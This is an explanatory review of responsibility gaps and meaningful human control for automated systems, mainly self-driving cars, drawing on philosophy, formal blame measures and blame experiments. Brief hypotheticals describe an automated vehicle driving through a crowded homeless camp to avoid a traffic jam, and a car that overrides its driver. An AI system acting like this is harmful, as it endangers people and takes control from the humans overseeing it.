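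Software has no feelings, so the cyclist cannot affect it emotionally. The engineers do have feelings, but they work in a large organisation and will probably never meet the cyclist. Vallor and Vierkant call this the *vulnerability gap*. They think a fine does not close this gap when the harm is grave, for example when an automated vehicle drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam.

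The proposal could improve later versions of the car, since engineers who had to listen to the cyclist might watch more closely for bad habits. It is less clear that it deals with fairness, because if blame were justified whenever it made people more careful, blaming innocent engineers would be acceptable. The engineers could instead be required to meet the cyclist, explain what happened and say what they will change, without being treated as guilty.

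Their argument about knowledge and control also proves less than they suggest. People control their actions imperfectly, but how much control they have still matters. A driver distracted by a billboard still has far more control over the car than an engineer who sold it a year earlier.

### Responsibility in a network

In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) reject the search for a separate responsible party. They call what people and machines do together "co-agency" and argue that responsibility arises from the relationships between them. Their main example is a case story that condenses observations from two research projects on sensors in psychotherapy for children and adolescents.

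Noah is in kindergarten when COVID-19 reaches Germany in 2020. He learns to wash his hands to protect his family, and everyone relies on him to do it. Two years later the habit has become a compulsion, and he insists that his father use a different sink. Three years after that, he begins therapy, and researchers offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate variability and skin conductance. When it detects rising stress, it gives him a gentle signal so he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge to wash takes over. The therapists hope the device will help him between weekly 45-minute sessions. His father worries about relying on something that nobody has fully validated.

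Kropp and Renner use the story to show that people, as well as machines, can act automatically. Noah washes his hands almost automatically, while the wristband serves a deliberate purpose. Nobody has a complete view of the treatment, since the therapists do not fully understand how the device processes its data and there are few comparable measurements from other children. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility is distributed across the arrangement, and becomes more fragmented when its members know too little about one another.

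Suppose the wristband fails to detect a rise in stress, and Noah washes his hands until they bleed. Telling his parents that the network is responsible would not help them find out whom to ask. Kropp and Renner say that accountability attaches to an agent who must answer for the consequences, so they too must eventually identify particular people or organisations.

Their approach is more useful before anything goes wrong. The therapists and technicians could agree who will check the readings, and the car's manufacturer could compare data from the whole fleet to see whether any car's behavior had changed. Noah's story also shows the harm that misplaced responsibility can do. As a small child, he felt responsible for keeping his family healthy, although he had neither the knowledge nor the means to do it.

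### Facts, meanings and the purpose of blame

The table applies the seven positions to the unforeseeable accident.

| Position | Who answers for the cyclist's injury? | What "responsible" mainly means |
|---|---|---|
| There is no gap, or none that matters | Nobody, if everyone took due care | Deserving blame |
| Responsibility stays with people | Whoever supervised or authorised the software | Being in charge |
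| Machines could have a share | Possibly the software, along with people | Filling a role that need not be human |
| People should take responsibility without fault | Whoever accepts it, stands in for the car or contributed | Owing an explanation or a remedy |
| Some gaps are welcome | Possibly nobody, but this gap has no benefit | Bearing the burden of a choice |
| Vulnerability is missing | People whom the cyclist's reaction can affect | Taking part in a practice that improves people |
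| Responsibility belongs to the network | The companies, the user and the car together | Having a part in a shared arrangement |

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Champagne and Königs differ over how far people can limit the risks of an autonomous machine, and engineers could investigate this for a particular design. If a simple monthly test would have revealed the car's new habit, the manufacturer may not have taken enough care, and Königs would say there was no gap. Whether an AI system can respond to reasons is also partly a factual question, and the answer may change as the systems change.

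Other disagreements disappear once "responsible" is replaced with a more exact term. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that Sparrow is mainly concerned with deserving punishment, while Kiener is concerned with owing an explanation. It could be that nobody deserves blame for the cyclist's injury but the manufacturer still owes the cyclist an explanation, so Königs and Kiener need not disagree about the car. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) considers the present concept of a gap defective for a related reason and would divide it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

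The disagreement about what blame is for is harder to resolve. If its purpose is to discourage carelessness, as Königs mostly assumes, little is lost when everyone was careful and nobody is to blame. If its purpose is to help people become more responsible, there may be a reason to involve the engineers even though they did nothing wrong. In earlier work, Danaher considered a third purpose, retribution, which victims may want for its own sake and which the cyclist would have to go without. Königs finds it odd to wish that more people deserved blame just to satisfy others' desire to blame someone. Vallor and Vierkant's account suggests that the cyclist may instead want the people behind the car to be affected by what it did.

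## Tying the machine's behaviour back to people

Most of the debate over responsibility gaps starts after an accident, when it may be too late to find anyone who had both knowledge and control. Supporters of *meaningful human control* want to prevent the gaps through design. They hold that a machine's function must follow people's intentions, and that someone must be in a position to take responsibility for how the machine performs it.

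The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it to demand that people keep control of decisions to use lethal force. Many governments agreed, but engineers had no detailed account of what to build. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They first argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but hardly controls anything. The user of the example car, who waits for a warning sound, has little more control.

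### Tracking and tracing

The account builds on guidance control, which Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires. Guidance control depends on the "mechanism" behind an action, meaning the process that led the person to act, such as ordinary deliberation. This mechanism has to meet two conditions.

First, the mechanism must respond to reasons. In a wide enough range of circumstances, it must let the person recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Some people with agoraphobia cannot go outside to help someone in danger, even though they know they should. They are not responsible for staying inside, because their phobia makes the mechanism too unresponsive to reasons.

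Second, the mechanism must be the person's own. People make it their own by seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the result is random and cannot blame the coin. A brainwashed person may still respond to reasons, but has grounds to disown the process behind those responses.

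Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and adapt each condition:

- **Tracking**, from responsiveness to reasons. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing**, from ownership. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

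The "system" includes the people, roads and laws around a car as well as the car itself.

The word "tracking" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The test depends on what would happen in other circumstances, so past success is not enough to pass it. For example, one program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking snow. Similarly, if the example car's software learned to detect cyclists by their shadows, it was tracking shadows, even if it detected cyclists reliably in daylight.

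Tracing extends an idea philosophers already apply to drunk drivers, who are responsible for a crash because they chose to drink, even if they could no longer drive properly when it happened. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow responsibility to be traced to other people too. A pilot whose cockpit system leaves no way to avoid a collision may be responsible for not having checked the system before the flight. But pilots rely on engineers and inspectors, and if an engineer or inspector failed, responsibility is traced to that person instead. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy for users.

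The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody satisfies the tracing condition, and there is a responsibility gap. The example car has much the same problem, because the manufacturer knew it had been tested little at night, but the user had the duty to watch the road.

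A system under meaningful human control can still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack. In their view the weapon meets both conditions, since it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame.

### A scale of reasons

The tracking condition does not specify which reasons are "relevant". In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they influence a machine's behaviour. Nearer reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the behaviour, but only their order matters. A vehicle on Mars responds about 14 minutes late to its operator's wish to steer, but that wish is still the nearest reason on its scale.

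The scale extends Michon's three levels of driving beyond the driver's plans to norms and values, and it includes the reasons of people who are nowhere near the car. In Michon's terms, software that steers a car has operational control of it. The scale is stricter about who can be in control because it contains only human reasons.

| Reason, nearest first | Michon's level | Typical holder | In the example car |
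|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Operational | User | To go faster now |
| Next manoeuvre | Tactical | User | To overtake a bus |
| Plan | Strategic | User | To get home soon, without an accident |
| Norm | None | Legislature | To be able to stop within the distance one can see |
| Value | None | Society | To protect life |

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple algorithm for handling conflicts:

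1. Respond to a nearer reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the nearest.

Suppose the user is late and presses the accelerator on the unlit road. At the higher speed, the car could not stop in time for something just beyond its sensors' range. The traffic code requires caution, so the first rule blocks the user's intention. The plan to get home is compatible with the code, so the car keeps going, but more slowly. The user's plan also supports this decision, because it includes getting home without an accident.

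The car that hit the cyclist did none of this. It may have responded every time the user pressed a pedal and still failed the tracking condition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reach a similar verdict on a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry. If the driver had braked in time, the car would have stopped, so it did respond to his immediate intentions. But it did not respond to his more general intention to arrive safely, because its sensors failed to recognise the lorry and it had not slowed down and pulled over earlier, when he ignored its prompts to stay alert. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control.

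Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a car that overrides its driver. John is riding home on autopilot, tired, when he comes to the scene of an accident. He knows he has a duty to stop, but he tries to accelerate past. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, and tells him to put on his safety vest and help. The legal duty to rescue overrides John's plan to get home because it is the more distant reason. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not advocate such cars, and they leave the choice of reasons to public debate.

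Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the system as a whole has to respond to reasons, and that people and good design can provide much of that response. For example, a separate lane for automated cars protects cyclists without the software having to understand anything about them. This is their reply to the objection that no software understands reasons well enough to weigh them.

### Scoring the tracing condition

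Simeon Calvert and colleagues devised a test for tracing called the *evaluation cascade*. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain, evaluators score four aspects of a system on a six-point scale, with 5 as the highest score:

- **A.** Does anyone exert operational control?
- **B.** Is a human involved?
- **C.** Does that person understand the system and know how to use it?
- **D.** Does that person understand their moral responsibility for it?

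Evaluators score each person on each aspect and use the highest score for that aspect. They then work from A to D, keeping the lowest score so far, so a strong score later cannot make up for a weak one earlier. Calvert's team tried this on a car that either a person or software could drive. The scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the final result was 2 out of 5.

The low scores were for understanding. A discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners suggests one cause. They thought that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure drivers understand the automated functions in the cars they buy.

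The cascade can also give too high a result, because it takes the best score for each aspect separately and so may combine one person's knowledge with another person's sense of responsibility. The table gives invented scores for the example car.

| Person | C. Understands the system | D. Understands own responsibility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Fleet manager | 2 | 2 | 2 |
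| User | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Highest** | **5** | **4** | **2** |

If A and B both score 5, the cascade gives this car 4 out of 5. Yet the engineer thinks night driving is the fleet company's concern, and the user does not know how poorly the software detects things in the dark. Tracing should rule out this split between knowledge and responsibility. Evaluators could avoid the mistake by taking each person's lower score and then the highest of those, which is 2.

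Either way, the scores are subjective, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not say how high someone must score to be a suitable target for blame.

### Four properties to design for

Engineers can see from a low score that something is wrong, but not what to change. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) uses tracking and tracing to derive four properties that designers can work on directly.

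The first is an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Carmakers already specify the conditions in which their automation can function, such as types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would also specify where it ought to function. The example car was able to drive down an unlit road, but a domain that accounted for cyclists would have excluded that road after dark.

The second property is that people and software have compatible representations of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. In the example, the car's user assumed that the software could see at night, and the software's designers assumed that the user could take over in two seconds.

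Third, people need enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Flemisch's group proposed this test, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues apply it beyond vehicles. A manager who has the final say over hiring but just signs off a program's recommendations has little real control over them.

The fourth property is a link between what the machine does and decisions by people who were aware of their moral responsibility. The link has to work both forward and backward in time. A fleet manager who approves night driving should realise at the time that they will be partly responsible for the consequences. If a cyclist is later injured, investigators should be able to easily trace the injury back to that approval. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition. For example, a manager could understand everything and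 still leave no record of the decision.

They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. A system that completely lacks any one of them is not under meaningful human control. Each property comes in degrees, however, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a Delft dissertation, reports a driving-simulator test of the four properties. The driver and the automation either steered together through the same wheel or took turns. After driving, participants rated statements based on the properties. Those who steered jointly gave higher ratings for having sufficient control, understanding the car and working together with it, but they did not feel significantly more responsible.

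The researchers also looked for signs of these perceptions in the recorded driving. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. No measurement predicted how responsible people felt across both arrangements, and Suryana concludes that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. If so, the car's logs could show that a user had their hands on the wheel, but not whether the user understood that they were responsible for the car. Most participants were students or academics with little experience of automated cars, so regular users might respond differently.

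### Whose reasons count

Many researchers have tried to build ethical values into automated cars. Suryana thinks meaningful human control adds the question of *whose* reasons a car follows. The scale of reasons sorts the possible answers, but it does not identify which ones matter in a particular manoeuvre or rank them.

Suryana therefore interviewed experts on automated vehicles, using overtaking a cyclist as a case study. On a narrow road, a passenger may want to get past, the cyclist wants plenty of room, and the road markings may forbid crossing the centre line. The interviews suggest that reasons from every level of the scale often apply at once and their importance depends on the situation. Suryana proposes leaving a car's existing planning software in place and adding a supervisory layer. This layer evaluates possible paths against the reasons of the people involved, and adjusts the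 car's behaviour when it departs from those reasons. Someone still has to decide which people to include and express their reasons as numbers.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's algorithm is simpler, but it treats more distant reasons as more important. If the user grabs the wheel and swerves across a solid line to avoid a child, the intention to swerve is immediate and the rule against crossing the line is more distant. Read literally, the algorithm blocks the swerve, even though protecting the child's life is a still more distant reason. It also can't resolve a conflict between two equally distant reasons, such as two traffic laws.

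Mecacci and Santoni de Sio present the algorithm as one possible policy, which puts safety ahead of individual freedom, and accept that reasonable people may prefer another. For road traffic, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an automated car should follow all the official rules and sometimes the unwritten conventions that road users rely on, but perhaps not a driver's personal interpretation of either. That would settle the conflict between the user who wants speed and the law that requires caution, but it would not help with the child, where following all the rules is the problem.

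Veluwenkamp (2022) raises the more basic difficulty that "reason" has two meanings. A *motivating* reason is the belief and desire that lead someone to act. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. The car's user may want to speed up because the road looks empty, but the cyclist in the dark is a normative reason to slow down, whether or not the user knows the cyclist is there.

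Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe reasons as intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp objects that the theory then loses the support of Fischer and Ravizza's account. People who are addicted or hypnotised still act on their beliefs and desires, but they lack control because they cannot respond to good reasons to act differently. Veluwenkamp concludes that the tracking condition should concern normative reasons, both near and distant.

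This correction creates another problem for supporters of the theory, who have used tracking partly to identify who controls a machine. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, which means that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. The cyclist's safety would then be as much the engineer's reason as the user's or the fleet manager's. A car that slowed down for the cyclist would be tracking a reason that all three shared, so its behaviour could not show which of them was in control.

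Veluwenkamp sees three options for the theory's supporters. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would put them at odds with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons and find a new justification for the theory. Or they could use only tracing, not tracking, to assign responsibility, the option Veluwenkamp prefers.

Under the third option, a weapon that carries out a commander's order for an unlawful attack would fail the tracking condition, because it ignores strong normative reasons not to attack. The attack would therefore not be under meaningful human control, although the commander would still be responsible through tracing. Meaningful human control would then be partly a standard of good behaviour, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not intend. This may be an advantage for a car manufacturer, whose engineers could use tracking to establish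 that the car must slow down where it cannot see, and tracing to identify who has to answer if it does not.

### Gates, switches and the last two seconds

A car could meet both conditions even if nobody could intervene at the critical moment. Nobody could have saved the cyclist in the last two seconds, however well they understood the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that control need not be close in time or space to its effects. They see the purpose of tracing as ensuring that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm beforehand, as well as finding someone to blame afterwards.

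*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a way to limit the word "control", which this reply may seem to extend to any decision about a machine. It distinguishes two causal roles that people can have while a system is operating. A person's involvement is *constitutive* if the system cannot produce a decision without them, and *corrective* if the system decides by default but the person can prevent or change the result. Baum and Laux compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

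At level 5 of Sheridan's scale of automation, a car overtakes only if the user approves (a gate), while at level 6 it overtakes unless the user cancels (a switch). On the scale, this is one more step towards automation, but the person's role changes in kind, from permitting the action to stopping it.

Neither role guarantees meaningful control. Someone who approves every request without looking is a gate, but adds no judgement. Someone acting as a switch has no meaningful control if they lack the time to intervene or don't know when to. Baum and Laux also warn about combining the roles, because people who take part in a process may find it harder to judge it critically. The example car's user has both roles, as a gate for the destination and a switch for the steering.

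Corrective involvement can happen at three times. It is *synchronous* if the person can change a decision before it takes effect. It is *asynchronous* if they review past decisions and change how the system will behave in future. It is *anticipatory* if they set limits in advance. Emergency braking, for example, happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person may be able to adjust how readily the brakes engage. Baum and Laux count this as corrective only if people can revise the setting after seeing how the system behaves; otherwise it is ordinary design.

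Nobody could have intervened at the moment of the collision, because the user's switch no longer worked in the last two seconds. The week before, however, the fleet manager could have set up a weekly review of late braking (asynchronous correction) or banned the vehicles from unlit roads (anticipatory correction). Either measure could have protected the cyclist.

That answer works only if someone had a reason to act. In the version of the example where the software learned on its own to neglect the roadside, and no one had cause to expect it, the manager had a switch but no reason to use it. Meaningful human control therefore gives no grounds for blaming anyone for that accident.

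## Measuring contributions and blame

Computer scientists have proposed a formula for how close someone came to deciding a particular outcome, and engineers have proposed another for how much a person adds, on average, to a machine's decisions. Psychologists have studied how people assign blame, and their results often differ from those of the formulas.

### Counting the changes that would have mattered

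A simple test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without a given action. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters caused the victory by this test, because the candidate would not have won without that vote. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody caused the victory.

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this result by asking what else would have to change before the vote mattered:

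*degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)*

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the agent's act. If no set of changes would do this, the act is not a cause and the degree is 0.

- **The 6–5 vote.** Each supporter's vote already decides the result, so *k* = 0 and the degree is 1. The five people who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.
- **The 11–0 vote.** Five other voters would have to switch sides, which would make the result 6–5, before any remaining supporter's vote was decisive. So *k* = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

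These degrees are not shares of a whole, since they add up to 6 in the close election and almost 2 in the unanimous one.

In the earlier case, a car stays off dark roads only if the manufacturer and the fleet company both ask for this. Neither company's silence is decisive, but it would be if the other company had asked. Because only that one change is needed, the measure gives each company a degree of responsibility of 1/2, whereas neither is responsible under Jiang and Naumov's test. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure matches the way people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively.

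Engineers can also use it to look for weak points. If a single component has a degree of 1 for keeping a system safe, the system fails whenever that component does.

The formula counts changes regardless of their size. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and may split them, another has a single vote, and both support the winner. One change, an even split of the 1,000 votes, would make the single vote decisive, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

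The degree of responsibility also depends on which possibilities the investigator allows. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model includes only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree is 0, and Suzy's is 1 if the investigator may imagine Billy's rock missing the bottle and 1/2 if not.

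The same choice arises with the car's user. The user's failure to brake has a degree of 1 if an investigator treats braking within two seconds as possible, and 0 if the investigator rules it out as unrealistic. The formula cannot settle whether the user had a real chance to stop the car, because someone has to decide that before applying it.

Chockler and Halpern account for what an agent knew with a separate measure, the *degree of blame*. It is the average of the agent's degree of responsibility across all the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

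One can also calculate blame from what the agent should have known. A fleet manager might have believed that running the car after dark had a 1% chance of causing an injury, but would have put the chance at 20% after reading the manufacturer's test reports. The degree of blame is 0.01 when calculated from the manager's actual belief and 0.2 when calculated from the better-informed one. Whether the manager had a duty to read the reports is a question for ethics or law.

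Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions of responsibility and blame. By these definitions, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They add that judging his decision morally would also require knowing what else he could have done and what would have followed.

### The human share of a decision

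These degrees describe one event after it has happened. A designer needs to know in advance how much a person will contribute over thousands of events, many of them uncertain. The engineers Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer developed a model for this purpose in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*.

ResQu is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and the toss of a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. The human share of responsibility is:

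*Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)*

*Z* is the action that the person and the machine end up taking, and *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about it. *Y₁* to *Yₘ* are the machine's measurements, *Yₐ* is its analysis of them and *Yₛ* is the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's measurements, analysis and selected action are known. In the model, only the person can account for this remainder. The share is 0 if these machine variables completely determine the final action, and 1 if the final action is independent of them.

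When a machine recommends one of two actions (*Y*) and a person makes the final choice (*X*), the formula becomes *H(X | Y) / H(X)*. Suppose a car recommends overtaking half the time and waiting half the time, and the user follows 90% of the recommendations of each kind. The two final actions are equally likely, so *H(X)* is one bit, and:

*H(X | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47*

The user's share is about 0.47, even though the user follows 90% of the recommendations. If the user follows 99%, the share falls to about 0.08.

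Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assume a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the weapon is. If the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the operator's share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero, even though the operator can overrule every decision. The share rises again when the operator and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, because a rational operator then has less reason to follow the weapon's advice.

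They conclude that a rule requiring a "human in the loop" can produce operators who satisfy it but change almost nothing. That is a useful warning, but the model ignores time. It gives the same share to an operator who must approve each attack and to one who can only cancel it, so it misses Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch. It also cannot represent the fact that the example car's warning came too late.

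A high share does not mean the person did the job well. A user who ignores the car's advice and tosses a coin has a share of 1, while a user who studies the road carefully and always reaches the same conclusion as the software has a share of 0. A user who always does the opposite of what the software recommends also has a share of 0. The formula omits what users knew, whether they had a duty to check, and whether they departed from the advice by mistake or to cause harm. Blame depends on these factors too, but Douer and Meyer offer the formula only as a measure of causal responsibility.

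### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether people behave as the formula predicts. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory inspectors. Each item appeared on a screen as a rectangle. Defective items were usually taller than intact ones, but their heights overlapped. A red or green signal showed an automatic classifier's verdict, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

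The two kinds of rectangle overlapped a lot for half the students, which made those students poor judges, and overlapped less for the other half. Every student judged 100 items with a weak classifier that was right 69% of the time and 100 with a strong one that was right 87% of the time.

The researchers compared three figures for each combination. The calculated share is what ResQu predicts for a perfectly rational inspector, the measured share comes from the students' actual choices, and felt responsibility is the students' rating of their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

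| Student | Classifier | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judge | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor judge | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good judge | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good judge | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The calculated and measured shares were mostly close, except when poor judges had a strong classifier. These judges should have followed it nearly always but often relied on their own judgment, and they would have done better by always copying its signal.

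In a second experiment, 30 more students, all poor judges, used two strong classifiers. One gave mistakes the same weights as the students did. The other was tuned to let almost no defects through, so it wrongly flagged 65% of the intact items. As the model predicted, students contributed much more when using the overcautious classifier. Their measured share was 85% with it and 43% with the other, compared with calculated shares of 73% and 12%. They also felt more responsible with the overcautious classifier (4.2, compared with 2.3).

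Across the six groups in the two experiments, the correlation between the average calculated and measured shares was 0.98. The model therefore ranked the situations well, but a correlation can be high even when the amounts are wrong. The measured share was more than 30 points above the calculated share in both experiments when a student who judged poorly worked with a strong classifier that shared the student's priorities, which is the combination designers of advanced machines will meet most often.

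Felt responsibility also followed the measured share closely (0.94), but it depended more on how good students thought the classifier was than on what they had contributed. The relationship may not hold for drivers. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) predicted that drivers' sense of responsibility in a partially automated car would be related to how often they took over and how far the car strayed from its intended path, but the data confirmed neither relationship. Exploratory results suggest that drivers may feel more responsible after large or late corrections than after subtle ones.

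### An operator who obeyed a false alarm

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and indicates that a full tank is empty. If the operator trusts the signal and presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

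The operator can walk to the tank and look inside, but this delays production. A needless inspection costs about 750 shekels, and flushing a tank that still holds milk costs about 5,040 on average. Because 99.975% of the alerts are true, even an operator who suspects a fault has only about a 0.2% chance of being right. The expected loss is about 11 shekels from flushing and about 748 from inspecting. A rational operator therefore obeys every alert, which means the machine completely determines the operator's actions and the operator's ResQu share is zero.

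The researchers asked five employees about a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator among them thought the operator in the story had mostly acted correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator in the story fully responsible, and the finance officer, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. In another case, the operator suspected a fault, inspected the tank and found it empty. Most of the five approved of this decision, but the supervisor, the finance officer and the production worker held the operator responsible for the delay, as they had for the ruined milk in the first case.

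The researchers call the answers anecdotal because they asked only five people. The supervisor still had a point, since in the story the supervisor on duty had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and the operator could have called to ask. The calculation allowed only two options, flushing and inspecting. If calling takes almost no effort, obeying a suspicious alert at once is no longer clearly the best choice, and a rational operator's share might be above zero.

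Douer and colleagues think people generally tend to hold others more responsible than themselves, and cite their laboratory experiments as further evidence. In the original report of those experiments, however, students gave higher ratings when asked about another person, but the question was worded differently, and the ratings for themselves and for others were similar after rescaling.

### Blame when both drivers fail

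Larger studies of blame have mostly used stories about cars. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes cars with a main driver and a second driver whose job was to correct the first. Either driver could be a person or a machine. An earlier version, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives detailed figures.

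In the study that compared all four pairings, 786 Americans each read two stories in which the car killed a pedestrian. In one, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver deserved blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them.

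| Main driver | Second driver | Who made a mistake | Rating of the person | Rating of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Person | Person | 87 | 16 |
| Person | Machine | Machine | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Person | Both | 73 | 57 |
| Person | Machine | Both | 78 | 53 |

Participants blamed people and machines alike when only one driver made a mistake, but blamed the machine less than the person when both did. When both drivers were machines and both made mistakes, their blame ratings were about 68. Sharing the car with a person therefore lowered the machine's blame rating by more than ten points for the same behaviour.

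In a study of 779 people, the same pattern appeared when participants rated a person and either the car or the company that made it, so they did not simply shift blame from the machine to the company. Participants in both studies rated the human and machine drivers as about equally competent, so a belief that machines are less capable does not explain the difference. In a third study, with 973 people, the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The difference between people and machines was no longer significant, so the effect may not extend to cases where the right action is unclear.

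Awad and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They worry that juries will be too lenient towards manufacturers when both drivers fail, and that the public will put too little pressure on companies to make these cars safer.

Other studies differ on whether people blame machines less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites work by Franklin and colleagues in which participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. It also cites an experiment in which blame was similar for a person, a group and a robot. Results also depend on what researchers ask. In another study it mentions, people held both users and developers responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more. These results make a general bias in favour of machines unlikely. Awad and colleagues' finding is narrower, since it concerns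 cases where a person and a machine share a task and both fail.

### Drivers who could not react in time

In Awad and colleagues' stories, the second driver could have prevented the death. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) examines blame when that is doubtful. In its story, a car has driven itself without trouble for a long time. It then encounters a situation it cannot handle and signals the driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes.

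The researchers recruited 250 people with driving licences, and 238 passed the attention checks. Each read one of five versions, in which Robyn was paying full attention, briefly distracted, or distracted for longer. The distraction was either deliberate, such as looking for a podcast, or unintentional, such as daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated Robyn's awareness of the road and ability to deal with the situation, and then how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer were.

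Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less aware of the road and less able to take over, yet they held a distracted Robyn more responsible than an attentive one. Whether the distraction was deliberate made no detectable difference. Participants also did not shift responsibility to anyone else when they thought Robyn was less able to respond. In the researchers' statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility was about 56 points below Robyn's on a 100-point scale, and the car's was about 65 points below.

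Beckers and colleagues call this unreasonable, because it breaks the rule from Flemisch's group that responsibility should not exceed ability. Many participants wrote that Robyn had chosen to use the car and had accepted the duty to supervise it, so they may have been judging that earlier choice. The choice is a good reason to blame a driver who reads the news on the entertainment system. It is a weaker reason to blame one whose mind wanders, since Bainbridge's evidence suggests that nobody can prevent this for long, and it is no reason to blame one who was paying full attention. Only a few participants mentioned such human limits, and the stories did not explain them. Most participants had rarely or never driven a partially automated car.

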